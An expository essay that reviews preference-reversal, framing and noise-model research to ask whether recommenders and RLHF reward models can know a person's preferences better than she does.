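# Constructed preferences and whether a predictor has a fact to get right

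## What a preference is, and what it would mean to predict one correctly

Recommender systems select films, products or posts for a person by predicting how much that person will like them. Companies that build AI chatbots use similar programs to predict which of two replies a person would pick. Both are *predictors*, algorithms that output what a given person prefers or will choose. Their success has encouraged the claim that an algorithm may know what people want better than they do.

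*You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reviews research that supports the claim. In these studies, models built from Facebook Likes judged people's personalities more accurately than friends, relatives and spouses did, and a recommender predicted which jokes a person would find funny better than that person's friends and family could. People also forecast their own enjoyment poorly. In one experiment, they did better when they knew only how another person had reacted to an event than when they knew what the event was, and a recommender draws on the reactions of millions of other people. But in the personality and joke studies, the people who did worse than the machines were judging someone else. Chen and colleagues analysed forecasts that members of MovieLens, a non-commercial film-rating site, had made of their own ratings for films they had not yet seen. The members'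 forecasts correlated 0.69 with the ratings they later gave (1 would be a perfect linear match), higher than the 0.34 for the site's own recommender and the 0.54 to 0.59 for recommenders the researchers trained.

A farmer and a weather service can disagree about tomorrow's rain, and a gauge in the field will show which of them was right, because their predictions don't affect whether it rains. For an algorithm to know better than a person what she wants, there has to be a comparable fact, one that is independent of the algorithm's output and that she can get wrong herself. In the MovieLens study, the member's own later rating served as the gauge. Whether a person's answer can serve that purpose depends on what a preference is.

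### Rankings and likings

Economists use "preference" to mean a ranking of options that meets two conditions. The ranking is *complete* if, for any options x and y, the person prefers x to y, prefers y to x, or is indifferent between them. It is *transitive* if someone who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. The psychologist Slovic (1995) notes in *The construction of preference* that both conditions are fundamental to utility theory. Together they let economists give each option a number, its utility u, such that u(x) is greater than u(y) exactly when the person ranks x above y. The theory also holds that people choose whatever they rank highest. An observer can then infer someone's ranking from her choices, which is what economists mean when they say that choices *reveal* preferences.

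The usual defence of transitivity is that people who violate it would lose money. Someone who prefers x to y, y to z and z to x would pay a little for each swap and end up with what she started with, but less money. Tversky and Kahneman (1986) report this argument in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, but add that some theorists still question transitivity.

In ordinary speech, a preference is a liking or a wanting, a state of mind that helps explain a choice but does not always match it. A guest who prefers lamb may eat the fish because the host cooked it. She may also have no view about which of two unfamiliar dishes she would rather eat. The economist's definition has no separate category for having no view, and the closest one, indifference, does not fit. A person who is indifferent between two jobs should take whichever one comes with an extra hundred dollars, but a person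 who has not worked out how to compare them may still be unable to choose after the bonus is added.

### Asking and describing

An observer never sees the ranking itself, only answers to questions about it. An *elicitation procedure* is a way of getting someone to express a preference. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988), in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, contrast two basic ones. In *choice*, a person selects one option from a set. In *matching*, she fills in a missing value to make two options equally attractive. For example, she might state what chance of winning $750 is as attractive as a one in ten chance of winning $2,500. Pricing is a form of matching, since she names the sum of money that is worth as much to her as the option. Rating scales are a related method.

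*Procedure invariance* is the principle that equivalent ways of asking should reveal the same preference. Similarly, a shopkeeper can compare two parcels on a pan balance or weigh each one alone on a scale, and the same parcel will be heavier either way, because each has a weight before anyone measures it. By this reasoning, a person who would choose cleaner air over a better computer should also put the higher cash value on the cleaner air. But Slovic reports an experiment he ran with Irwin, Lichtenstein and McClelland in which 41% of respondents chose the air and put the higher price on the computer, a pattern psychologists call a *preference reversal*.

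*Description invariance* is the principle that equivalent descriptions of the options should lead to the same preference. A shopper should like a packet of ground beef equally whether the label gives the share of lean meat or the share of fat. Psychologists call a violation of this principle a *framing effect*. In a study of lung cancer treatments that Tversky and Kahneman describe, 247 people read that of 100 patients who have surgery, 90 live through the post-operative period, 68 are alive after a year and 34 after five years; for radiation therapy the figures were 100, 77 and 22. Another 336 people read the same statistics as numbers of deaths. In the group that read about survival, 18% favoured radiation, compared with 44% in the group that read about deaths. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians than among patients at a clinic.

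Tversky and Kahneman count two descriptions as equivalent if the decision maker would, on reflection, see them as describing the same problem. The descriptions behind some apparent framing effects may fail that test. Weber and Johnson, in *Constructing Preferences from Memory*, cite work by McKenzie and colleagues on phrasings that look logically equivalent but convey different information. A butcher who advertises the lean share of his beef may be hinting that it is leaner than most, and a shopper who takes the hint has not violated any principle of choice. This objection is weaker against the cancer study, where each group had complete figures for both treatments and could have converted deaths into survivors by subtraction.

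Economists need both principles because, if a person's ranking changes with the wording or the response format, no single set of utilities fits all her answers. An observer who infers her ranking from her answers will then get different results depending on which answers he uses.

### The constructed-preference thesis

Findings of this kind led psychologists to propose that preferences are, in Slovic's words, "often constructed—not merely revealed—in the process of elicitation." A constructed preference is one a person puts together while answering, from whatever considerations are salient at the time. Someone comparing two flats might go by rent alone because rent matters most to her. She might instead ignore the features the flats share, or keep adding considerations until one flat seems better in every way that matters. Each of these strategies is reasonable, but they can lead her to choose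 different flats.

Slovic claims only that preferences are often constructed, and he applies the claim to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes, surgical treatments and environmental policies. We don't need the thesis to explain why a lifelong coffee drinker orders coffee at breakfast.

The idea that preferences are constructed took some time to develop. After Lichtenstein and Slovic showed in 1971 that preferences could vary with the mode of response, researchers called them "labile", or changeable, which still implied that people had preferences. *Knowing What You Want* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1980) went further. It described as an "article of faith" among students of judgement the belief that people hold reasonably well-defined opinions about what is desirable, and that careful questioning can bring these out. That belief treats the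 elicitation procedure as neutral. The paper argued that when people do not know what they want, the procedure can become a major force in shaping the values they express. It may confuse them into random error, hint at a "correct" response, or lead them to sound more definite than they are.

By the early 1990s, researchers were describing preferences as constructed rather than labile. Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1992), in *Behavioral Decision Research*, reviewed the whole field from what they called a constructive processing perspective. A companion paper from the same year, Payne, Bettman and colleagues' *A constructive process view of decision making*, extended the thesis to preferences for "objects of any complexity", a wider scope than Slovic's. Bettman, Luce and Payne (1998), in *Constructive Consumer Choice Processes*, argued that because people have limited capacity to process information,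 they often come to a purchase without a well-defined preference and use whichever strategy suits the task. By the time Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006) edited *The Construction of Preference*, which shares its title with Slovic's article, the idea had spread to law, marketing, philosophy, environmental policy and economics.

Two chapters in that volume support the thesis that preferences are constructed, but both hold that people build them from materials they had before the question was asked, even where they had no finished ranking. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, write that people cannot know what they want in every possible situation and must build specific preferences out of more basic values. Weber and Johnson treat a preference as the product of a search through memory for past reactions to similar things. The result depends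 on the order in which a person considers merits and drawbacks, and on what has recently come to mind, so a preference can change without being invented afresh each time. Some researchers hold that people also have inherent preferences, which appear whatever procedure is used to elicit them.

### Three umpires

Tversky and Thaler's (1990) article on preference reversals, *Anomalies*, sets out the possible positions with an old baseball joke, which Slovic later used to open his own article. Three umpires discuss how they call pitches, that is, how they rule them balls or strikes. One says he calls them as he sees them, another says he calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them."

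One view is that values exist in a person much as body temperature does, and that people perceive and report them as well as they can, possibly with bias, like an umpire who calls pitches as he sees them. A second view is that people know their preferences directly, as they know the multiplication table, like an umpire who calls pitches as they are. A third is that people construct a preference when they answer, like an umpire who says pitches are nothing until he calls them. Tversky and Thaler judged that the research fitted this third view best.

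How well a predictor can do depends on which view is right. If people know their preferences as they know that seven eights are fifty-six, a predictor can at best agree with them. If a preference resembles a temperature, a predictor could be more accurate than the person, as a thermometer is more accurate than someone's sense of whether she is feverish. The claim that algorithms know better tacitly relies on this view. If no preference exists until the person is asked, a predictor might still forecast the answer, but it could not show that the answer was mistaken. This is the *no-fact argument*, which holds that no predictor can know a preference better than the person does if the preference did not exist before the question. The joke suggests one complication, because even for the most assertive umpire, the ball crossed the plate at some height before he called it.

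### How a predictor learns, and how researchers score it

A predictor learns from recorded answers. In the MovieLens study, Chen and colleagues built several predictors, starting with up to 33 million ratings on a scale from half a star to five stars. One of their methods, matrix factorization, gives every member and every film a list of 64 numbers and predicts a high rating where the two lists fit together well. The numbers mean nothing at first. The training program compares the model's predictions with the recorded ratings and adjusts the numbers in small steps to reduce the error. The recorded rating is the *label*, the answer that counts as correct.

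Scoring also uses labels, but ones the model has not seen. The researchers took 551 cases in which a member had forecast a rating and then, at least a day later, entered a real one. They compared both the member's forecast and the machines' forecasts with that later rating. The members were off by 0.61 stars on average and the best machine by 0.72. The researchers also took pairs of films that one member later rated differently and checked whether the forecasts put them in the right order. The members' forecasts did so 72% of the time and those of the site's own recommender 56%, compared with 50% for guessing at random. The trained recommenders scored 64% to 67%, too close to the members for the data to show which was better.

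In setting up the comparison, the researchers write each rating as a sum:

*rating* = *q* + *μ* + *τ* + *ε*

Here *q* is the film's general appeal, *μ* is how generously the member uses the scale, *τ* is the personal match between this member and this film, and *ε* is noise, which includes the mood and company of the evening and the imprecision of turning an experience into stars. The equation expresses the temperature view in algebra, and to use it is to assume that a match of some definite size exists and that the rating measures it with error.

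For films that people have already watched, the assumption looks fairly safe. In 1,444 cases a member rated the same film twice, a median of three years apart. The two ratings correlated at 0.86, although they were identical only 49% of the time. Something evidently lasts, though it may partly be memory of the earlier rating. But because both ratings used the same half-star scale, their agreement shows stability over time and cannot test procedure invariance.

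The assumption is less safe for the predictors behind chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), paid annotators compare pairs of replies, a *reward model* learns to predict which reply they pick, and developers then tune the chatbot to produce replies that the model scores highly. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that this procedure assumes each annotator has a preference between the replies and that the task captures it. They think this is plausible where one reply is clearly better, but doubtful for unfamiliar or value-laden judgements, such as whether a reply is harmful or politically neutral. When they excluded the least consistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The labels therefore depend considerably on whose answers are counted, though an inconsistent annotator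 may have a preference and report it carelessly.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes experiments in which changing only the wording of the preference question changed people's answers, and with them the reward function the algorithm learned. The size of the effect varied with the setting. The paper recommends such changes as a way to make answers fit the preference model better.

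A good score therefore shows that a predictor can forecast labels, but leaves open whether a label records something that was already true of the person before she answered. Suppose a company trains one predictor on people's choices between cleaner air and a better computer, and another on the prices they put on the same two things. For the 41% who reversed in the experiment by Slovic and his colleagues, the predictor trained on choices should output the air and the one trained on prices should output the computer. Each could score perfectly on new answers of the kind it was trained on. If those people ranked the two before anyone asked, at least one predictor is wrong about the ranking despite its perfect score. If they did not, there was no prior ranking for either predictor to get right, though both forecast the answers correctly.

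## When two ways of asking give opposite preferences

The experiment on cleaner air and a better computer came late in a line of research that began with gambles. Gambles suit this research because a few numbers describe them completely, so a person faces the same chances of the same sums whether the question is "which would you choose?" or "what is it worth to you?"

In 1968 Slovic and Lichtenstein noticed that people who chose between gambles, or rated how attractive the gambles were, relied mostly on the chances of winning and losing, while people who named a price relied mostly on the sums of money. If the two procedures draw attention to different features, it should be possible to design a pair of gambles where people choose one but put the higher price on the other.

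### One pair of bets

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, designed several such pairs. One consisted of:

- a safe bet, with a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- a long shot, with a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

A bet's expected value is its average result per play over a long run of plays. To find it, multiply each outcome by its probability and add the results:

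*safe bet:* 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95

*long shot:* 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94

Only a cent separates the two bets, so a person could reasonably prefer either. Suppose a student chooses the safe bet. About an hour later, the experimenter tells her that she owns a ticket to play each bet and asks for the lowest price at which she would sell it. She asks $3.90 for the safe bet, which pays at most $4, and $6 for the long shot, which has a $16 prize. Her lowest selling price should be the sum she values as much as the bet, so she should ask more for the bet she prefers. Yet she asks more for the long shot, which she turned down earlier.

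In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 male students (73%) answered like this every time they had chosen the safe bet in a pair, later asking more for the long shot. Overall, the students chose the safe bet about half the time but put the higher price on the long shot in 88% of cases. Lichtenstein and Slovic ran two more experiments, one with buying prices and one with real money.

| Experiment | People | Price | Stakes | Chose safe bet, priced long shot higher | Chose long shot, priced safe bet higher |
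|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 173 | selling | imaginary | 42.5% | 3.1% |
| 2 | 66 | buying | imaginary | 27.1% | 12.7% |
| 3 | 14 | selling | real | 32.1% | 4.8% |

Buying prices produced fewer of the predicted reversals than selling prices did, because people offer less for a bet than they demand for giving it up, and this lowered the inflated prices of the long shots. Utility theory would suggest the opposite, since it allows choices to disagree somewhat with buying prices but not with selling prices.

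### Indifference, carelessness and random error

Weak preferences do not seem to explain the reversals. The students marked how strongly they preferred each bet they chose, from 1 for slight to 4 for very strong. Among choices of the safe bet, the average rating was 3.10 when the student later reversed and 3.06 when he did not.

The third experiment was designed to reduce careless answers. Fourteen students played the bets on a roulette wheel and could win up to $8. They made every choice and set every price three times. The experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before the third, which was binding. The rules of sale rewarded honest prices. A spin of the wheel set a counter-offer, and if it equalled or beat the student's price, he received the counter-offer; otherwise he played the bet. Asking too much could make him miss an offer worth more than the bet, and asking too little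 could make him sell for less than it was worth. Eleven of the 14 still made the predicted reversal at least some of the time.

Reversals could also come from measurement noise, random variation in answers around a preference that stays the same. To test this, Lichtenstein and Slovic supposed that a person truly prefers the safe bet with probability *p*, and misreports that preference with probability *r* when choosing and *s* when pricing. The share of responses that combine choosing the safe bet with pricing the long shot higher should then be

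*p*(1 − *r*)*s* + (1 − *p*)*r*(1 − *s*)

The part before the plus sign is the share of people who truly prefer the safe bet but make a mistake when they set prices. The rest is the share who truly prefer the long shot but make a mistake when they choose. Similar expressions give the other three combinations of answers. To fit the observed shares, *p*(1 − *p*) would have to equal 0.295 in the first experiment, 0.315 in the second and 0.270 in the third. But *p*(1 − *p*) cannot exceed 0.25, the value it takes when *p* is one half. At that value, reversals in the two directions should be equally common, but in all three experiments one direction was far more common. This model assumes that everyone has the same error rates. O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* that, with more flexible assumptions, most published reversal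 experiments are compatible with stable preferences.

After the third experiment, the experimenter interviewed the 11 students who had reversed and urged them to resolve the inconsistency. If they resisted, he showed them how he could exploit it as a "money pump". In the example above, he would sell the student the long shot for $6, the value she put on it. He would then offer to swap it for the safe bet, which she prefers, and buy that back for $3.90. She would have no bet and $2.10 less, and he could begin again. Six of the 11 changed some answers after a little persuasion, and three only after hearing about the money pump. The other two refused to change anything and insisted their answers reflected their true feelings.

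One student said he used "two different models" for choosing and pricing. Another defended his price for a long shot by saying it was less than half the prize. When the experimenter pointed out that the chance of winning was only 7 in 36, he replied that he had looked at the odds when choosing but at the prizes when pricing.

### Economists try to get rid of the effect

Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the experiment in 1973 at the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas. One bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both have an expected value of nine chips, or $2.25. Slovic reports that 87% of the people who chose the safer bet asked a higher price for the other one.

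In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, the economists Grether and Plott (1979) described their experiments as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They listed 13 criticisms and possible artefacts, any of which might have made reversals irrelevant to economics. They strengthened the incentives, controlled for the order of the tasks and for money won during the experiment, and allowed people to say that they were indifferent between two bets. They also checked whether people were inflating their selling prices out of a habit of haggling. Because people might have behaved oddly when the experimenters were psychologists, Grether and Plott ran the study themselves. To their surprise, people still reversed their preferences. Reversals appeared to be more common with real incentives than without, although later work has questioned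 the measure behind that comparison.

Pommerehne, Schneider and Zweifel strengthened the incentives by raising the payoffs and giving the bets in each pair different expected values, so that a wrong answer would cost participants money. Reilly put the money on a desk in front of each participant and increased the possible losses. He found somewhat fewer reversals than Grether and Plott had, but still a substantial number. Only Chu and Chu in 1990 and Cox and Grether in 1994 eliminated them, in market settings with repeated rounds, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. People can evidently learn to make their choices and prices agree when disagreement costs them money. But the market could be helping them discover a preference they had all along, or pushing them to adopt one.

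### Circular preferences or a change of procedure?

A reversal shows that either procedure invariance fails, or the person's preferences are intransitive, or both. Suppose procedure invariance holds, so that the student in the example is indifferent between each bet and the price she puts on it. Then she prefers the safe bet to the long shot, values the long shot as much as $6, prefers $6 to $3.90, and values $3.90 as much as the safe bet. These preferences form a cycle, so they are intransitive. Loomes and Sugden, and separately Fishburn, developed theories of choice that do not assume transitivity.

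In 1990 Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman distinguished the possibilities by adding a sum of cash that lay between a person's two prices, say $5, and asking people to choose between that sum and each bet. Suppose the student still chooses the safe bet over the long shot. If she also takes the long shot over $5 and $5 over the safe bet, her choices alone form a circle. If she instead takes $5 over the long shot, which she priced at $6, that price is too high to match her choices. If she takes the safe bet over $5 after pricing it at $3.90, that price is too low.

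People reversed their preferences in 40 to 50% of cases. Intransitive choices accounted for only 10% of these reversals, and the other 90% violated procedure invariance. By far the most common cause, which explained nearly two-thirds of the reversals, was that people priced the long shot too high to match their choices. Tversky and his colleagues called this overpricing, but the term means only that prices and choices didn't match, not that the choices reveal the true preference and the prices distort it.

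### How the procedure changes what counts

Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people overprice long shots because they start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually by too little. Slovic, Griffin and Tversky later proposed a more general principle, *scale compatibility*: a feature of an option counts for more when it is in the same units as the answer. A prize in dollars is easier to translate into a price in dollars than a probability is, and a question about dollars also draws attention to the dollars in the option.

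The second experiment in the 1971 paper fits this well. People chose the safe bet 73% of the time when the long shot carried the larger possible loss, but only 34% of the time when the safe bet did. The difference in losses had no such effect on prices. The larger the long shot's prize was relative to the safe bet's, the more people priced the long shot above the safe bet (a correlation of 0.55), but the ratio of the prizes had almost no relation to how many people chose the long shot.

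Scale compatibility also predicts that reversals should be rarer when the prizes are not money. When Slovic, Griffin and Tversky offered prizes such as a week's pass to all the cinemas in town or dinner for two at a good restaurant, the rate of reversals fell from 41% to 24%. Reversals also occur without gambles. When people chose between $1,600 in a year and a half and $2,500 in five years, 74% took the earlier payment. But when they stated the smallest immediate sum they would accept in exchange for each, 75% put a higher price on the later one.

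But scale compatibility leaves the remaining 24% unexplained, and *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* proposed a second effect, which concerns choice. In one of its experiments, people considered two road-safety programmes. Programme X would cut annual deaths to 500 at a cost of $55 million, and programme Y would cut them to 570 at a cost of $12 million. When asked to choose, 67% picked X, which saves more lives. Other groups saw the same problem with one of the four numbers missing and filled it in so that the programmes were equally attractive. If someone wrote that X would have to cost $40 million to be as good as Y, the researchers inferred that this person would reject X at $55 million. By this reasoning, only 4% of the people who did the matching task favoured X. The experiment compared different people, so it did not show any individual reversing a preference, but a gap of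 63 percentage points is much too large to attribute to differences between the groups.

The paper explains the gap by letting the weight of each attribute depend on the procedure. In a simple form, the value of programme *x* under procedure *m* is

*V*ₘ(*x*) = *w*ₘ · *f*(*x*) + (1 − *w*ₘ) · *g*(*x*)

Here *f* scores the programme on lives, *g* scores it on cost, and *w*ₘ is the weight on lives when the researcher uses procedure *m*. Procedure invariance requires *w*ₘ to be the same for every *m*. Suppose X scores 1 on lives and 0 on cost, and Y scores 0 on lives and 1 on cost. Then X has value *w*ₘ and Y has value 1 − *w*ₘ, so a person favours X whenever *w*ₘ is above one half. If her weight on lives is 0.6 when she chooses and 0.4 when she matches, she favours X when choosing and Y when matching, even though *f* and *g* stay the same.

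People may give lives more weight when choosing than when matching because they can simply choose the option that is better on the attribute that matters most. This takes less effort than working out an exchange rate and is easier to justify. Matching requires them to state how much money makes up for how many deaths. The same effect may contribute to reversals between gambles if people regard the chance of winning as the more important attribute.

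A change of weights may not fully explain these reversals. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) compared attractiveness ratings with buying prices in three experiments, and contingent weighting did not fit the data. They proposed that the procedure changes how people combine the information, not just how they weight it. They also varied the mix of gambles that people saw, which changed the numbers people gave but hardly changed how they ranked the gambles.

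### Whatever reasons come to mind

These models describe a shift in weights but do not fully explain where the weights come from. According to Payne, Bettman and Johnson, the strategy a person uses depends partly on the form of the answer, the complexity of the task and the time available. A different question can therefore lead to a different preference.

Shafir, Simonson and Tversky emphasise reasons, and argue that each procedure brings some considerations to mind more than others. Their account fits the experiment on air and computers. Someone who has to choose looks for a reason she can defend, and cleaner air gives her a nobler one than computers do. Someone who has to name a price thinks of what things cost, and computers, unlike clean air, have familiar prices.

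A person's view of the individual features can also shift while she is deciding. Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak (2004), in *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction*, had 80 students rate features of jobs, including a short commute, a private office, a higher salary and more holiday, and then choose between two offers, each with two of the good features and two bad ones. One job was in a lively part of town and the other in a dull industrial area, and the researchers varied which was which. 92% chose a company called Splendor when it had the lively location, and 72% chose its rival when the rival had it. When the students rated the original features again, their ratings had moved in favour of the job they had picked, even though a lively location is no reason to care more about having a private office.

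In a second experiment, without the difference in location, the researchers asked students to delay their decision and collected their ratings in the meantime. Students who leaned towards one company had already shifted their ratings in its favour, so they were not just justifying a choice they had made. There was no reliable shift yet among those who leaned towards the other company. The two groups' ratings had also differed before they saw either offer, so their earlier preferences influenced their choice, and deciding then widened the difference.

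### The same outcomes in different words

The best-known violation of description invariance comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600 Americans unless the government acted. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and a programme with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of this group, 72% chose the certain programme. Another group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second carried a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In this group, 78% chose the gamble.

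If 200 of the 600 people survive, 400 die, so both groups faced the same pair of programmes. Each programme would also save 200 people on average. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that the wording determines whether people see the outcomes as gains or losses, and that people tend to avoid risk when they see gains and seek it when they see losses.

One weakness of the problem is that it describes the two programmes unevenly. The certain programme "saves 200", and readers must work out what happens to the other 400, while the description of the gamble includes both possible outcomes. DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions in Gains and Losses*, tested 18 combinations of wording, in which the description of each option mentioned only its good side, only its bad side or both. Much of the variation in people's choices depended on which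 sides were mentioned. But framing the options as gains or losses still affected choices when both descriptions were complete, although only 97 people saw complete descriptions.

DeKay (2024) then ran a larger replication, published in 2026, with 1,697 participants matched to US Census data on age, gender, race, ethnicity, region and income. Each participant made four choices, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. The earlier effects all reappeared, including the one for complete descriptions, which 477 people saw this time. Uneven wording therefore explains only part of the framing effect.

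### What a single ranking would have to do

If we take these answers at face value, no single ranking produces them all. Even if only one of the procedures reveals a person's ranking, a reversal does not show which one.

The experiments do not show that people lack rankings altogether. Lichtenstein and Slovic designed pairs of bets with similar expected values to produce reversals. The money pump relies on people preferring more money to less, which nobody disputes. The answers are also systematic, since Lichtenstein and Slovic predicted the direction of the reversals before they collected any data.

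A predictor could use that regularity, but only if it took the procedure into account. In the first experiment, a student's choice and prices disagreed in 45.6% of cases, and in each of those cases a single ranking would contradict either the choice or the prices.

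## Telling a constructed preference from a noisy measurement

A person who steps on a bathroom scale three times might see 70.2, 69.8 and 70.1 kilograms, even though her weight is the same each time. Her answers about what she wants may also vary because she is tired, distracted or makes an arithmetic mistake, while her preference stays the same. The no-fact argument applies only where no preference existed before the question, so before we apply it to conflicting answers, we need to know how much her answers could conflict if her preference were stable.

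### One value, two rates

On the *random-utility view*, a person has a fixed preference, and each answer she gives reflects that preference plus random noise. O'Donoghue and colleagues build such a model to compare choices with *valuations*, their term for matching tasks such as pricing.

Suppose a lottery ticket is worth exactly $12 to a woman who can have either the ticket or $14. In the model, she acts as if the ticket were worth

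*v* + *ε*

where *v* is its true value to her, $12, and *ε* is noise that takes a new value each time she answers. When she chooses, she takes the cash if $14 is more than *v* + *ε*. When she prices the ticket, she states *v* + *ε*, and any price below $14 counts as favouring the cash.

The noise can differ in size between the two tasks. If it follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of $4 when she chooses and $2 when she prices, she takes the cash in 69% of her choices but prices the ticket below $14 in 84% of her valuations. The rates differ even though the ticket is worth $12 to her in both tasks.

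Both rates are above one half, as the model implies if the noise is symmetric, meaning that it is as likely to raise her answer by any given amount as to lower it by that amount. The ticket is worth less than $14 to her, so she must favour the cash more than half the time under either procedure. If it were worth more than $14, both rates would be below one half. Under the random-utility view, then, the rates can differ between procedures, but a person should favour the same option more than half the time under all of them.

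This one-half rule fails if the noise is lopsided. Suppose the woman prices the ticket $3 too high three times in four and $9 too low the rest of the time. Her errors average zero, but she usually states $15 and so appears to prefer the ticket to $14. O'Donoghue and colleagues show that if errors only have to average zero, a stable preference is compatible with any combination of rates, so no experiment of this kind could count against it.

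### Totals that seem to reverse

Researchers seldom ask anyone the same question often enough to measure that person's own rates. They usually compare totals across many people, and totals can appear to reverse when no individual does. Here is an invented population that contains two groups:

| Group | Share of population | Chance of choosing the safer bet | Chance of valuing the safer bet higher |
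|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| B | 40% | 0.45 | 0.05 |

The totals are

*by choice:* 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.72

*by valuation:* 0.60 × 0.55 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.35

Each person leans the same way under both procedures, towards the safer bet in group A and the riskier one in group B. But a researcher who saw only the totals would report that 72% of people prefer the safer bet when they choose and 35% prefer it when they state values.

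This example needs a particular pattern of noise. People in group A answer almost at random when they state values, and people in group B do so when they choose, so which procedure is noisier depends on which bet a person prefers. If noise were independent of preferences, a total of 72% by choice would be compatible with a total as low as 36% by valuation, but not with 35%. If preferences were also spread symmetrically around the average, the two totals would have to fall on the same side of 50%, just as one person's rates do.

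### Most experiments pass the test

O'Donoghue and colleagues used these limits to re-examine the evidence. They tested the null hypothesis that each person has a single value for an option and uses it both when choosing and when stating a value.

They assembled two datasets. The first contains 323 earlier experiments, 314 of them from the literature on preference reversals. The other nine compare a single choice with the same choice in a *price list*, where people choose repeatedly between an option and a series of rising amounts. The second contains 424 experiments from two recent studies by McGranaghan and colleagues, in which the same people made choices and stated values. People favoured the safer option more often when choosing than when valuing the options in 72% of the earlier experiments and 80% of the newer ones, as the usual account of reversals predicts.

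The conventional test asks whether the two totals are equal, which assumes that choices and valuations are equally noisy. The other tests relax that assumption. The table gives the share of experiments in which each test rejected stable preferences:

| What the test assumes about noise and people | 323 earlier experiments | 424 newer experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Noise is identical in both procedures | 67% | 55% |
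| Noise is symmetric and unrelated to preferences, and preferences are symmetric around the average | 20% | 12% |
| Noise is symmetric and unrelated to preferences | 9% | 0.5% |
| Noise is symmetric | 3% | 0% |

Chance explains part of the drop. Under the assumptions in the second row, 45% of the earlier experiments had totals on opposite sides of one half, but many of those totals were so close to one half that sampling error could have put them on opposite sides.

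These results make a gap between totals weaker evidence that a preference is absent. They don't show that preferences are stable, because the looser tests would miss many real changes. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, for instance, about half of the choices favoured the safe bet, but only 12% of the pairs of prices did. A choice total so close to one half can hardly contradict a valuation total above or below one half, however large the gap.

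### What the same person's answers reveal

A sharper test links each person's choice to her own valuation. Suppose people value a lottery at $30 on average, and one woman states a value of $20. Some of that difference is probably noise, so her true value is likely a little above $20. If she then chooses between the lottery and $20, she should take the cash less than half the time.

In the newer data, O'Donoghue and colleagues found 3,280 cases in which the amount on offer was close to the value the person had stated. When that amount was below the group's average valuation, the model predicts that people would take the safer option less than half the time, but they took it 55% of the time. When the amount was above the average, they took the safer option 63% of the time, which is consistent with the model.

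For a more powerful test, the researchers sorted the newer experiments into 84 groupings. Each kept the same valuation task but varied the amount people could choose. They assumed that both preferences and noise follow bell curves, and estimated the average preference once from choices and once from valuations. The two averages differed significantly in 65 or 69 of the groupings, roughly 80%, depending on the estimation method.

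The differences had no consistent direction, so they do not fit the usual summary that people are cautious when they choose and take risks when they state values. Choosing was the more cautious procedure in 54% of groupings by one method and 48% by the other. When people compared a certain sum with a lottery with two possible outcomes, they tended to be more cautious when choosing, by about $2 in expected value. When the lottery had three possible outcomes, they tended to be more cautious when stating values, by $1.63 or $3.27 depending on the method. When they compared two lotteries with two outcomes each, neither procedure was reliably more cautious.

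People's choices and valuations also agreed a good deal. For the middle half of the groupings, the lower limit on the correlation between the preferences behind the two ranged from 0.31 to 0.42. These are lower limits because noise in the answers hides some of the agreement. People who valued a lottery more than others did also tended to choose it more, which would be surprising if they made up each answer from nothing.

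Each of these tests relies on assumptions about noise, so a rejection could mean that people's preferences changed between procedures, or that their preferences held and the noise had a different shape from the one assumed. There is some sign of the second problem in the newer data, where the typical valuation was $2.77 above the average. The valuations therefore did not form the symmetric curve that the strongest tests require, and the 80% figure depends on an assumption that the data only roughly satisfy.

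Researchers could rely less on such assumptions by asking each person the same questions many times under each procedure. They could then check whether her choice rates fall on the same side of one half. They would still have to assume that noise is symmetric, but they would not have to guess how preferences and noise vary across a population.

### Noise that pushes one way

Even a clear breach of the one-half rule could come from a stable preference, because a procedure can bias how people report it. O'Donoghue and colleagues cite two working papers from 2026 that develop this idea. Bouchouicha, Oprea, Vieder and Wu compare choices made one at a time with choices in a list, and Shubatt and Yang compare different kinds of valuation. Both papers start from *noisy coding*, the idea that the mind represents values imprecisely. Procedures make different demands on people, so this imprecision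 can distort their answers by different amounts. Both papers report experiments that fit their accounts.

Imprecision can turn into bias. Suppose the woman with the $12 ticket is unsure of its value, and her estimate drifts towards $20, the value of a typical ticket. Choosing between the ticket and $14 in cash is easy, so her estimate rises only to $13 and she takes the cash. Naming a price is harder, so her estimate rises to $16 and she prices the ticket above the cash. Her preference has reversed, and would do so reliably, even though the ticket was worth $12 to her all along.

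An advocate of constructed preferences would say that she constructs one value when she chooses and another when she prices, and that neither is a distorted version of an underlying $12. We can't tell from her two answers which description is right. The noisy-coding account is more convincing if it predicts the size and direction of the drift in new tasks from a single underlying value. If researchers have to assume a different underlying value for every procedure, the stable preference no longer explains anything.

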